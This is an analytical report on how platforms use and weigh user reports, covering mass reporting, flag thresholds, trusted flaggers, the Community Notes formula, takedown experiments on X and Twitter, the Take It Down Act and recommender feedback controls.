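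People who earn a living from their posts are exposed to mass reporting because they cannot keep a low profile. Meisner (2023), in *The weaponization of platform governance*, interviewed social media creators who had been targets. He describes mass reporting as a form of harassment, often automated, that is meant to trigger takedowns and account bans. Because the platform itself imposes these penalties, creators have few places to turn, and the attacks can also restrict their access to the platform's support. Duffy and Meisner (2022), in *Platform governance at the margins*, interviewed 30 creators and found that they already depend on systems they cannot inspect.

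Interviews with victims cannot show how common mass reporting is. A creator usually cannot see who reported her, so she may blame a campaign for a removal that began with one report or with detection software. Hostile users can also attack the organisations that receive reports. After public announcements about trusted flaggers in Germany, attackers targeted REspect! and then Quint et al.'s survey, from which the researchers had to remove 156 fake responses.

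A platform has more information than a creator and can look for signs of coordination, such as a burst of reports out of proportion to the number of people who have recently seen the post. It needs to compare reports with views because popular posts attract many reports without any campaign. In Etienne and Çelebi's data, reported Instagram posts in the US had received an average of roughly 500 false news reports each, and posts with disputable claims tended to receive more than irrelevant ones.

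Links between the reporting accounts are another sign of abuse, such as when the same accounts repeatedly report the same targets. But friends supporting a woman after someone threatens her may produce a similar pattern, so links are more suspicious when the accounts also have a record of inaccurate reports. Filing many reports does not by itself make a user suspect. One Instagram user in Etienne and Çelebi's data filed 1,175 reports about 37 items. Ten of those items were in the sample, and fact-checkers had confirmed that eight were misinformation.

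Even when all these signs are present, they are evidence only about the reporters. A platform can give a hostile group's reports less weight, but a moderator still has to judge the post itself, because the group may have found a real violation.

### Effects on precision and detection rate

In the first section's example, users reported 80 comments, including 40 of the site's 100 threats, so precision was 50% and the detection rate was 40%. If half of those reports had never arrived, with threats and harmless comments equally affected, the detection rate would fall to 20% but precision would still be 50%. A platform that monitored only precision would miss the drop. Precision would also fall if the missing reports came mostly from careful users who had given up, but it would rise if users had stopped reporting only trivial things.

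Biased reports lower the detection rate for abuse of whichever side has fewer supporters among the readers. But the larger effect may be on precision, because most political comments are criticism rather than abuse. Suppose everyone on a forum is on the same side of the climate dispute and flags at the rates in Enock and colleagues' experiment. Each side is the target of 100 abusive comments and 2,000 critical ones, and one person reads each comment. Readers would flag about 57 abusive and 92 critical comments about their own side, for a precision of 38%. They would flag about 49 abusive and 10 critical comments about the other side, for a precision of 83%. Their opponents would get slightly less protection from abuse and would be far more likely to have their legitimate criticism reported.

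Hostile reports can do a lot of harm without lowering precision much. If a group files 200 reports against one harmless comment on the original site, the number of reported comments rises only from 80 to 81, and precision falls from 50% to 49%. The attack becomes obvious if the platform counts reports instead of comments, because the share that concern real threats drops from 50% to 14%, assuming one report for each of the original 80 comments. The detection rate does not change at first, but it can fall later if the extra reports delay moderators and other users stop reporting, or if the target loses her account and can no longer report threats against her.

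## Turning reports into a decision about content

A platform must decide how to handle each reported post, even though some reports are careless, partisan or malicious. The simplest rule is to act once a post gets enough flags. This works well when people flag independently but fails when they coordinate, so platforms and researchers have tried to work out which flags to trust.

### From report to decision

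When 40 people report the same threat, a moderator needs to read it only once. The platform can merge their reports into one case, but it should keep the number of reports, when they were made and the reasons people chose, because these help it rank the case and spot a campaign. It can also group copies of the same post. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a page about the company's system of user-written corrections, Meta looks for nearly identical posts and asks contributors whether a correction to one belongs on the others too. Asking makes sense because a copy of a threat may be a news outlet's report about it.

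The platform then ranks the cases. Ofcom points out that if moderators took the oldest first, a very harmful, fast-spreading post would wait behind every trivial report that came in before it. Meta ranks cases by how likely the post is to break a rule, how quickly people are sharing it and how severe the harm could be.

A platform can combine these criteria by multiplying them. Suppose a threat is 60% likely to break the rules, 500 more people will see it before a moderator does, and the platform rates the harm at 10 points per view. A spam post is 95% likely to break the rules, 4,000 more people will see it, and the harm is 1 point per view. The threat scores 3,000 and the spam 3,800, so moderators review the spam first. If the platform rated the threat at 20 points per view, they would review the threat first. The order depends on how severe the platform judges each harm to be, which no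 data can determine. Counting views also undervalues a threat in a private message, which does nearly all its harm to one person.

Detection software usually gives a confidence level with each result, and platforms let it remove posts without a moderator when that level is high enough. They do this far more for some violations than others. Ofcom cites Pinterest's figures for late 2022, when fully automated tools accounted for 99% of removals for spam but 3% of removals for self-harm and harmful behaviour. Spam is repetitive, whereas a post about self-harm may encourage it or describe a recovery.

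A moderator who is unsure about a case can pass it to a more senior colleague. The platform can also choose something milder than removal, such as a warning label, an age limit or a restriction on sharing. It then tells the reporter and the author what it decided, and either may be able to appeal.

### How many flags are enough

In this example, 1 post in 1,000 breaks the rules and 1,000 people see each post. Each viewer has a 0.5% chance of flagging a violating post and a 0.02% chance of flagging a harmless one. A violating post therefore gets five flags on average and a harmless post gets 0.2. If people flag independently, the number of flags follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, unconnected events.

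Before anyone flags a post, the odds that it violates are 1 to 999. By Bayes' rule, exactly *k* flags multiply those odds by 25^*k* × e^−4.8, where 25 is the ratio of the two flagging rates. The second factor, about 0.008, lowers the odds because a violating post would usually have drawn several flags by now, so very few flags are evidence against a violation. With three flags, the multiplier is 15,625 × 0.00823, or about 129. The odds become 129 to 999, a probability of 11%.

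The table gives the results for a million posts, of which 1,000 violate the rules.

| Flags | Chance that a post with exactly this many violates | Violating posts removed if this is the threshold | Harmless posts removed if this is the threshold | Precision of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 960 | about 17,500 | 5% |
| 3 | 11% | 875 | about 1,150 | 43% |
| 4 | 76% | 735 | 57 | 93% |
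| 5 | 99% | 560 | 2 | 99.6% |

Precision is higher than the chance that a post exactly at the threshold is violating, because the rule also removes posts with more flags, which are more likely to violate. Raising the threshold from three flags to four leaves up about 1,090 more harmless posts and 140 more violating ones.

The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. Suppose the platform considers it four times as bad to remove a harmless post as to leave a violating one up. It should then remove a post automatically only if the chance of a violation is above 80%. The platform would send a post with four flags to a moderator and immediately remove a post with five.

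These thresholds apply only to posts with about 1,000 viewers. A harmless post with 100,000 viewers gets 20 flags on average, so a fixed threshold of four would remove nearly every popular post. The threshold therefore has to rise with the number of viewers.

### Twenty coordinated accounts

Suppose 20 accounts, five times the threshold of four, agree to flag a harmless post that has 1,000 viewers. The formula treats their flags as independent and puts the odds of a violation at more than 10^22 to 1. If the group would have flagged the post whatever it contained, and nobody else flagged it, the evidence actually puts the chance of a violation at less than 1 in 100,000.

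Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. At 21 flags, the group would need only one unconnected reader to flag the post too, which would happen for 18% of harmless posts. Fewer than one in ten million ordinary violating posts would reach 21 flags, so the rule would catch almost nothing except the targets of campaigns. Sending every flagged post to a moderator protects authors better, but 20 accounts can each flag hundreds of posts and fill the queue.

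### Weighting reporters by their record

A platform can give more weight to flags from people whose past reports were accurate. In the threshold example, each flag multiplies the odds of a violation by 25. If a user's record shows that she flags violating posts at only five times the rate she flags harmless ones, her flag should multiply the odds by 5 instead. A flag from someone who flags both at the same rate should leave the odds unchanged, and so should twenty such flags, which means the attack fails.

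The platform has to learn these rates from a small number of past reports, and one correct report does not prove that someone is always right. A common solution is to start everyone with an imaginary record. If half of all reports on the site are correct, the platform could credit each new user with five correct reports out of ten. Someone whose only real report was correct then has an estimated precision of 6/11, or 55%. Someone with 45 correct reports out of 50 has 50/60, or 83%.

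Two computer science papers from 2018 developed this idea for false news. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek et al.) used flags to select a few stories a day for an expert to check, then used the expert's verdicts to update estimates of each user's accuracy. The algorithm sometimes chose a story mainly to learn more about the users who had flagged it. Without such tests, a platform would keep relying on the users it already trusted and never learn how accurate the others were. *Leveraging the Crowd to Detect and Reduce the Spread of Fake News and Misinformation* (Kim et al.) addressed when to send a story for checking. Waiting for more flags makes a check less likely to be wasted, but more people see the story in the meantime. The algorithm, tested on data from Twitter and Weibo, balanced that exposure against the effort of checking.

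Article 23 of the Digital Services Act has since made a crude form of weighting a legal requirement. Online platforms must temporarily stop processing notices from people who often submit manifestly unfounded ones, after warning them.

An attacker can get around weighting by reporting obvious spam until his accounts have excellent records, then using them against a target. A platform can make this harder by keeping separate records for spam and harassment, and by counting accounts that always act together as one. A more basic weakness is that the record measures agreement with the platform's moderators. If they keep misreading a dialect or a coded insult, users who understand it and report it correctly will have their later reports count for less.

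### Trusted flaggers

The Digital Services Act also gives priority to reports from trusted flaggers. A national regulator can grant this status, for particular kinds of illegal content, to an organisation that is competent, independent of platforms, and careful and accurate in its reports. The priority affects only the order of review, so the platform can still reject the reports. The regulator can suspend or withdraw the status if the reports are inaccurate or poorly supported.

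This remedy holds up well against mass reporting because twenty anonymous accounts cannot pass themselves off as an accredited organisation. Its weakness is that accredited organisations have limited capacity. *There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026) draws on interviews with eight people from seven trusted flaggers in late 2025, when the EU's public list had 46. One organisation had spent six to seven months and more than 200 hours of staff time on its application. Accreditation had brought the organisations no money. Several had no staff who worked only on flagging, and one shared the task among "whoever has time".

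The platforms' own systems used up some of that time. Meta accepted only 20 web addresses per report, so one organisation had to split a large case into many small ones. It had previously sent everything in an email. Another platform allowed ten addresses at a time, through a link that expired after an hour. One organisation was certain that some posts broke specific laws, but the platform thanked it and replied that the posts did not violate its terms of service. An organisation that reports counterfeit goods and similar violations had a very high success rate, which it attributed to the law being clearer there than for political content.

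It is also hard to check whether platforms give these notices priority. The flaggers disagreed about whether to count the time from when they sent a notice or from when the platform acknowledged it, and platforms never acknowledged some notices. One interviewee had sent dozens of reports but thought perhaps fewer than ten appeared in the EU's public database of moderation decisions.

The seven organisations volunteered for the study, and Sekwenz and colleagues did not interview platforms or regulators, who might explain the limits differently. Some legal scholars worry instead that the system is too powerful and will lead platforms to remove too much, especially if a public authority becomes a trusted flagger and can have lawful speech removed without openly ordering it. Priority also helps only causes that have an organisation with enough staff to apply.

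### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, lets ordinary users write short notes that correct a post or add context to it. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Software then decides which notes everyone can see, but it does not simply count the ratings. The post stays up, so the system suits misleading claims better than threats.

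The software originally went by majority and showed a note if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. But contributors tended to approve of notes from their own side, so a large enough group could get its notes published without any support from its opponents. In February 2022, the company switched to a formula that predicts how each person will rate each note, as described by Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*:

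predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, iᵤ is the leniency of rater *u*, and iₙ is the general helpfulness of note *n*. The positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints are fᵤ and fₙ. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it.

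The software estimates each rater's position from the ratings alone. It codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, compares its predictions with the real ratings, and adjusts all the values until the errors are as small as possible. This method, called matrix factorisation, reduces a huge table of raters and notes to a few numbers for each. People who rate notes similarly end up close together on the scale. The software also penalises large values, five times as heavily for helpfulness as for position, so it attributes support for a note to helpfulness only where shared viewpoint cannot explain it. The basic rule is to show a note if iₙ is at least 0.40.

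Suppose μ is 0.3 and every rater has average leniency (iᵤ = 0) and a position of either +1 or −1. Ten people rate each of two notes. This example omits the penalty to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from raters at +1 | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Helpful ratings from raters at −1 | 0 of 1 | 4 of 5 |
| Share of all raters who found it helpful | 90% | 80% |
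| Old rule (at least 84%) | Shown | Not shown |
| Position of the note, fₙ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Helpfulness of the note, iₙ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| New rule (iₙ at least 0.40) | Not shown | Shown |

For note A, the prediction has to be 1 for raters at +1 and 0 for the rater at −1. So 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0, which gives iₙ = 0.2 and fₙ = 0.5. Adding 20 more supporters at +1 would change neither number. For note B, both sides give an average of 0.8, so viewpoint has no effect (fₙ = 0) and the note's helpfulness, iₙ, is 0.5.

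A coordinated group can still manipulate which notes are published. Its accounts could pose as opponents in earlier ratings and then agree on the note the group wants to publish. The group may also be able to suppress a note by rating it unhelpful. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that reached helpful status in about three hours. The account that the note corrected then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost its status after about a day. That channel and another made at least 20 similar appeals, though this does not prove that the subscribers caused the change.

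X has some protection against this. It ignores people who have rated fewer than ten notes and filters out raters who persistently disagree with the consensus, which is a form of weighting by record. The filter can also exclude people who are right when most others are wrong. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites a proposal to weight raters by demonstrated reliability instead, because rewarding agreement pressures minorities to rate like the majority.

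Andreou and Sirivianos also question whether one scale is enough. They refitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, largely separate from left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the second scale and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But a single scale can overlook agreement between two people who support the same party but differ on whether to trust health agencies.

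### Whether notes work

The new formula seems to have made the raters less partisan. Bertani and colleagues studied notes and ratings from before and after the change. Their measure of how neatly contributors split into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65, although the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. Whether the notes improved is less clear. Ten evaluators scored 80 notes from after the change higher on average than 80 from before it, but the difference could be due to chance. The platform also changed in other ways over the same months.

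Notes that are displayed seem to slow the spread of the posts they are attached to, though the evidence is mixed. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) compared reposts before and after a note appeared with those of a control group, and estimated that notes reduced reposts by 62% on average. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites a similar estimate of 61%, but also a later analysis by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

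The larger problem is delay. Half of the reposts in a post's first 36 hours happen within 5.75 hours, and only 13.5% of helpful notes appear by then. A note that appears at 5.75 hours and cuts later reposts by 62% would prevent about 31% of the total. Bertani and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours. If the remaining reposts halved every 5.75 hours, only about 4% would remain at 26 hours, and the note would prevent less than 3% of the total. Very late notes may even increase engagement. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), views and replies grew faster after notes that arrived at 47 hours or later, perhaps because the notes drew attention to old posts.

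Most notes never appear. In June 2026, the share published was 10.85%, according to Andreou and Sirivianos. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the media watchdog NewsGuard examined 189 posts on X that repeated false election claims it had already debunked. It found notes on 13 of them, or 6.9%, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). Partisans are unlikely to agree about election fraud, so the figure may not apply to other subjects.

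X now lets software write notes, which could reduce the delay, but people still have to rate them. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, an account by the developer of one such program, warns that an accurate, neutrally worded note may still not persuade the raters.

Other platforms are adopting the Community Notes system anyway. Meta has replaced professional fact-checkers with its own version in the United States, and in September 2026 it began tests in 16 Latin American countries, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation, said notes were not an adequate replacement.

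### Comparing four procedures

Weighting and bridging change how much a user's opinion counts. A platform also has to choose who takes part in the decision and whether the author can answer before a post comes down. Chang, Segura and Zhang (2024), in *Decentralizing Content Moderation*, compare four procedures in a mathematical model:

- Central review: the platform decides without hearing from users.
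- Flagging: a reader who is harmed can ask the platform to remove the post.
- Counter-notice: the author can contest the reader's request, and the reader then decides whether to take the dispute to the platform.
- Voting: after a reader's request, users vote on removal, and the platform decides only if too few vote for it.

In the model, a post harms a reader by some amount and is worth some amount to its author. Removal is correct if the harm is greater than the value. Sending a notice takes time. When a case reaches the platform, the platform removes the post with a fixed probability, regardless of its harm or value.

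Suppose a post does 3 units of harm to a reader and is worth 6 to its author, so it should stay up. A notice costs 1 unit, and the platform sides with the reader half the time. Under flagging, the reader expects to gain 1.5 units at a cost of 1, so he flags the post, which then has a 50% chance of wrongful removal. Under counter-notice, the author would contest his notice, since she expects to save 3 units at a cost of 1. The reader would then need a second notice, bringing his total cost to 2 against an expected gain of 1.5. He foresees this and doesn't complain, so the post stays up.

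This is why counter-notice causes the least wrongful removal in the model. Voting leaves the fewest harmful posts up if the people harmed are numerous enough to win, but it ignores how strongly each person feels. Central review places the least burden on users but ranks worst in the model on both kinds of error. Its last place for wrongful removal is doubtful, though, because the printed equation overstates that error sixfold.

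The biggest assumption is that the platform decides by chance. A moderator who reads the post should do better than a coin toss, which would make central review and flagging more accurate than they appear in the model. The model also leaves out fake accounts, which could win a vote as easily as they reach a flag threshold. Its most accurate procedure is a series of notices and counter-notices that continues until one side gives up, somewhat like the discussion pages on Wikipedia. This works if the person who cares more holds out longer. But the winner may be the person with more free time, and a woman who has received a threat may not want to keep arguing with the man who sent it.

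### Contesting a decision

Most platforms hear from a post's author only after acting on the post. The Digital Services Act gives people in the EU several ways to challenge the decision. Article 17 requires a platform to give the author a specific statement of reasons when it removes a post, restricts it, makes it less visible, or suspends the account. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, the law or rule it applied, and whether it used automated tools.

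Article 20 then gives the author at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. A person who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not leave them entirely to software. If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets either person take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. That body cannot bind the platform, but the platform must normally pay the body's fees if the user wins. Anyone can also go to court. The smallest companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21.

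Appeals can correct the damage from mass reporting. One trusted flagger whom Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed helps owners of credible accounts get them restored. The same person complained that some large pages had come back after three removals and were being restored a fourth time, which made more work for the organisation each time.

The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how many mistakes remain. At a threshold of four flags, the platform in the example removed 735 violating posts and 57 harmless ones. Suppose 30% of the wronged authors and 10% of the rule-breaking authors appeal, and reviewers restore 90% of the harmless posts and none of the others. The platform would receive about 91 appeals and reject 83% of them, which might suggest that its removals were mostly sound. It would have restored 15 harmless posts, and the other 42 would still be down.

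## Whether reporting changes what platforms remove and recommend

The numbers of reports and removals that a platform can publish don't measure the effect of reporting, because its software might have found the same posts later or another user might have reported them. Measuring that effect requires comparing reported posts with similar posts that nobody in the study reported. Researchers who have tried this have mostly worked from outside the platforms, using ordinary accounts and the buttons available to every user.

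### Randomly reporting hateful tweets

The most careful test took place on Twitter before Elon Musk bought it. Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, collected 6,148 tweets over two months, each by a different author. Nearly all contained a slur about disability, and the rest contained a term that denies the Holocaust. Twitter's hateful conduct policy covered both. Each day he used 11 accounts to report a random half of the previous day's tweets. For three weeks afterward, he tracked the tweets, their authors and the people they had replied to. The paper dates the sample to July and August 2020, but the trial's registration, *Content Moderation and Online Behavior* (Jimenez Duran, 2021), gives a start date in June 2021.

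The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if reporting had no effect.

| Outcome within three weeks | Effect of a report | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets that Twitter removed | Up from 2.1% to 3.5% | 0.001 |
| Time the authors spent posting and liking | Up 7.5% | 0.11 |
| Share of the authors' later tweets that were hateful | Down 1.7% | Not significant |
| Time spent posting and liking by everyone the tweets replied to | Up 10% | 0.028 |
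| The same, only for people the tweets attacked | Up 13.4% | 0.008 |

Reporting therefore led Twitter to remove more tweets, but only about one extra tweet for every 70 reports. Some of the other reported tweets may not have broken Twitter's rules. When Jiménez-Durán paid people to classify the tweets, a majority of raters called 30% of them hate speech and 61% merely offensive. Even if only that 30% broke the rules, and every removed tweet was among them, Twitter removed less than 12% of the reported violations.

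The experiment measures the effect of one more report. Other users could report tweets in either group, and Twitter's software was scanning both, so the experiment cannot show what Twitter would have missed if nobody had reported anything. Removals also understate how often Twitter responded. The company told Jiménez-Durán that 270 of the 3,074 accounts he was assigned to report had broken its rules, but he could find no visible penalty in 114 of those cases. Twitter may have temporarily locked those accounts.

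Jiménez-Durán concludes that moderation does not necessarily moderate users, because the people who wrote the tweets kept tweeting as much as before and about as hatefully. This is limited evidence for the conclusion, because reporting changed the outcome for so few tweets that even a strong effect on the people who wrote them would hardly change the average. For example, if losing a tweet made someone post half as much hate, an extra 1.4 removals per 100 tweets would lower the average by only 0.7%.

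The increase in activity among people who had been attacked is harder to explain. Twitter confirmed a violation in 8.8% of the reported cases. If only the people attacked in those cases reacted, they would have had to become about 150% more active to raise the average by 13.4%. That would be a very large reaction, but Twitter did not announce every penalty, so people in other cases may have noticed a penalty too. They were probably not responding to removals, because reporting did not significantly affect whether Twitter removed tweets that attacked someone. Jiménez-Durán suggests that some of them had also reported the tweet and received a message that Twitter had acted. He could not test this because Twitter keeps users' reports private.

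If the effect is real, Twitter had a commercial reason to act on reports, because users who spend more time on the site see more advertisements. Jiménez-Durán roughly estimated the gain at $5 to $8 per report per week, based partly on how many advertisements he saw among 50 tweets. In the 2021 paper he wrote that moderation marginally increases advertising revenue. In the abstract of the 2022 version, *The economics of content moderation* (Jiménez-Durán, 2022), he claimed only that it can.

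Users greatly overestimated how often Twitter acted against hateful tweets. In a separate survey of 3,027 American users, the median guess was that Twitter penalised 36% of hateful tweets or their authors within a month. The real share was 3.6% for tweets that most raters considered hateful and 9.1% for tweets that all raters did. People wanted about $34 to give up social media for a week, whether they were told the higher or the lower figure.

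These removal rates date from before Twitter changed its owner, its name and some of its practices. X has kept most of Twitter's definitions of what breaks the rules but has moved towards "softer sanctions", according to research quoted in Tech Policy Press' *What Are the Politics of a Platform?*. A report that led to a removal in 2021 might now only make a tweet less visible.

### The same picture under two procedures

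A newer experiment on X tested whether a report is more effective when it is backed by a law. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used AI to generate nude pictures of five fictional women. After checking that none of the women resembled a real person, they posted each picture ten times from new accounts. They then contacted X in the women's names.

For 25 of the 50 posts, the researchers filed a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law that requires platforms to remove copyrighted material promptly after a valid complaint. For the other 25, they used X's own form for reporting nudity shared without consent, which X's rules prohibit.

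X removed all 25 posts in the copyright group within 25 hours, after an average of 20.3 hours, and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the other 25 posts in three weeks, did not respond to the reports about them, and did not penalize the accounts that had posted them.

Chance cannot plausibly explain this gap, although the 50 posts were not independent tests. X removed all the copies of each woman's picture within minutes of each other, so it may have made only about five decisions in the copyright group.

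The cause is less certain than the difference. The researchers attribute it to the legal force of copyright, but the two procedures differed in other ways:

- The copyright notices were longer, because X had asked for more information when the researchers tried a brief one in a pretest.
- X's form for non-consensual nudity requires official identification, which a fictional woman does not have.
- X allows nudity that everyone involved has agreed to, so a moderator has to work out whether the woman consented. A copyright notice comes with a link to the original picture.
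- The posts had an average of eight views each, so a queue that put widely seen posts first would have left them until last.

Any of these could have delayed a decision on the nudity reports. They explain the three weeks of silence less convincingly, because X could have asked for whatever was missing, as it did with the short copyright notice.

Copyright complaints are a poor substitute for a working privacy procedure. A woman usually owns the copyright only if she took the picture herself, which excludes pictures a former partner took and most deepfakes. X also gives the complainant's name and street address to the person who posted the picture, who may be the man she is afraid of.

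The copyright procedure can be slow on other sites. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined copyright notices about intimate images across many web hosts and found that only 4% of the reported addresses were gone within 48 hours. Outside commercial pornography, the sites that people reported most often were small. A large company with a legal department and a lot to lose may respond faster to the same law.

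### The 48-hour rule

Since 19 May 2026, people in the United States have been able to use the Take It Down Act to request the removal of intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without owning the picture. Platforms must comply within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty and can seek $53,088 per violation, according to Hindi (2026) in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*.

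A request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a statement that the person believes in good faith that it was published without consent. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies that it knows of. This requirement would have mattered on X, where Li and colleagues found in pretests that reporting one copy of a picture left the duplicates online, even those on the same account.

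People still need to find the reporting form, and they may not have an account on the site where their picture appears. When the US removal requirement took effect, Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* compared how platforms accepted requests. Bluesky users had to log in to report a deepfake. Google Search had an option for images that falsely show a person in a sexual act.

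The main objection to the Act is that it encourages false requests. A platform often cannot establish within two days whether the person in a picture agreed to its publication. It risks the penalty if it leaves up an image that it should have removed, but removing a lawful image only loses it one post and perhaps annoys a user, and the Act protects it from legal claims as long as it acted in good faith.

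Suppose a wrongful removal costs the platform $50 in complaints and lost business, and it expects to pay the full penalty for every image it wrongly leaves up. It would then save money by removing any image with more than about a 0.1% chance of violating the Act. The platform in the previous section, which considered a wrongful removal four times as bad as a missed violation, removed an image only if that chance was above 80%. In practice, the FTC will not learn of every failure. If it penalised one in a hundred, the threshold would rise to about 9%, so the incentive to remove lawful images depends heavily on how strictly the agency enforces the Act.

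US copyright law has some safeguards against such mistakes that the Take It Down Act lacks. The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice to have it restored, and anyone who knowingly makes a false claim can be liable for damages.

Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that false requests would often succeed. The researchers invented the women who claimed to own the 25 pictures, generating their addresses at random and picking their jobs from a list, and X granted every request. The result supports both sides of the argument, because X, under legal pressure, removed abusive pictures quickly but did not find out that the complainants were invented.

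The risk varies with the content. Platforms can easily reject a request to remove a photograph of a fully dressed politician, since the Act covers only intimate images. Lawful nudity, such as the work of adult performers, is at greater risk because rivals or harassers could claim to be the person shown. Li, the lead researcher, told Hindi that legal pressure works but that a law requiring fast removals could cause "collateral damage". She also pointed out that victims still have to search for the images, report them, check what happened and start again when the images reappear on another site.

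### Meta's decision to wait for reports

The Take It Down Act makes platforms act faster on reports, and Meta has made some of its moderation depend on them. In January 2025, the company announced that its software would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, Meta would generally wait for someone to report the post before acting. Meta said its software had been removing too many harmless posts.

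This looks like a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that lets them observe the effect of changing one factor. The prevalence of violating content should rise noticeably unless users catch most of what the software used to find. Prevalence is the share of content views that go to violating content. Meta estimates it from a random sample, so it includes posts that nobody reported.

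Meta's figures for the first quarter of 2025 showed small increases in views of bullying and violent content on Facebook. Bullying and harassment made up 7 to 8 of every 10,000 views, up from 6 to 7 in the previous quarter. Violent and graphic content made up about 9, also up from 6 to 7, an increase of over a third if the earlier figure was 6.5. Meta also said it made about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States over the same period.

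These results are consistent with Meta having accepted slightly more harmful content in exchange for far fewer wrongful removals, but they do not establish it, because Meta made several other changes at the same time. It relaxed its rules on hateful speech, so fewer posts counted as violations and the measured prevalence of hate speech would fall even if users saw the same posts. It also raised the confidence threshold for automated removals and began to replace fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes. The amount of abuse that people post also varies. Meta attributed the increase in bullying to a surge in March, but it had no comparison group to show whether the surge would have had as much effect under the old system.

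The fall in mistakes may also reflect fewer removals rather than more accurate ones. If a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and later removes 500 with the same error rate, its mistakes fall from 100 to 50 but its precision stays at 90%. To judge whether user reports are a better basis for removal than software, an outsider would need the share of removals that were wrong, separately for posts that users reported and posts that software found.

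Even a full set of such figures would come from the company that made the decision, whose own reviewers label the sample and decide what counts as a mistake. If Meta retrained those reviewers, measured prevalence could rise or fall without any change in what users see. Meta could have run a better test by keeping the old detection system for a random tenth of posts and having independent reviewers compare those posts with the rest, without telling them which system had handled each post.

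A small change in the average over all views could also mean a large change for a few people. Bullying often happens in small groups, where few people are likely to report it. A rise of one view in 10,000 would be barely noticeable if spread evenly over all users, but much worse if it fell mainly on bullied teenagers.

### Telling a recommender to stop

Software picks most of the videos people see on YouTube and TikTok. A user who dislikes its choices can press a button such as "not interested". This flags the system's behaviour rather than a rule violation. The video stays online, and the most she can hope for is a change in her own later recommendations.

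*Does This Button Work?* describes the Mozilla Foundation's 2022 test of four such controls on YouTube with 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers installed a browser extension with a button for rejecting videos. Mozilla randomly assigned them to groups in which a click sent YouTube the signal from one of the four controls or, for comparison, no signal. The researchers counted later recommendations that resembled a rejected video. Engadget reports the share of such recommendations that each control prevented.

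| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented | Still shown, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

The least effective control was the one whose name most clearly describes what a frustrated user wants. The most effective was worded as a command about a single channel. Its effect was limited, probably because similar videos kept arriving from other channels.

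The percentages depend on what counts as unwanted. A person who rejects a video about a football match may be tired of football or may have already seen that match. If she still wanted other football videos, the researchers would have counted some welcome recommendations as failures. Volunteers for a study of YouTube's controls may also be unusually annoyed with its recommendations. That matters less for the comparison between controls, because Mozilla assigned the controls at random.

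YouTube may well have changed its software since 2022. The most recent evidence on this kind of control comes from TikTok and uses the researchers' own accounts. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a way to clone an account by replaying its viewing history to TikTok's servers. This let them give two accounts the same history, treat them differently and attribute any difference in their feeds to that treatment.

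The audit covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs per topic. An account first watched 25 videos on the topic from a search, then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. The researchers then cloned the account. Over the next 200 videos, some copies skipped those on the topic, while others watched them and then marked them "Not Interested". For a final 200 videos, half of the copies went back to watching videos on the topic, and the others carried on as before.

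Skipping videos and selecting "Not Interested" both reduced the number of videos on the unwanted topic, and "Not Interested" usually worked better. It did so even though the accounts using it watched each video first, which TikTok may have treated as a sign of interest. But users may not find the option, because it appears only in the share menu or after a long press on the video.

After the reduction, many of the accounts that started watching the topic again soon had feeds full of it, which Kaplan and colleagues call a "relapse". This happened more often for cooking and fitness than for betting. For most users, it is reasonable to assume that someone who starts watching cooking videos again probably wants more of them. It is a worse assumption for someone who rejected dieting videos because she was recovering from an eating disorder and then watched a few in a bad week. The accounts that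 relapsed had stopped pressing the button and started watching the topic again at the same time, so the experiment does not show what happens to a user who only stops pressing the button.

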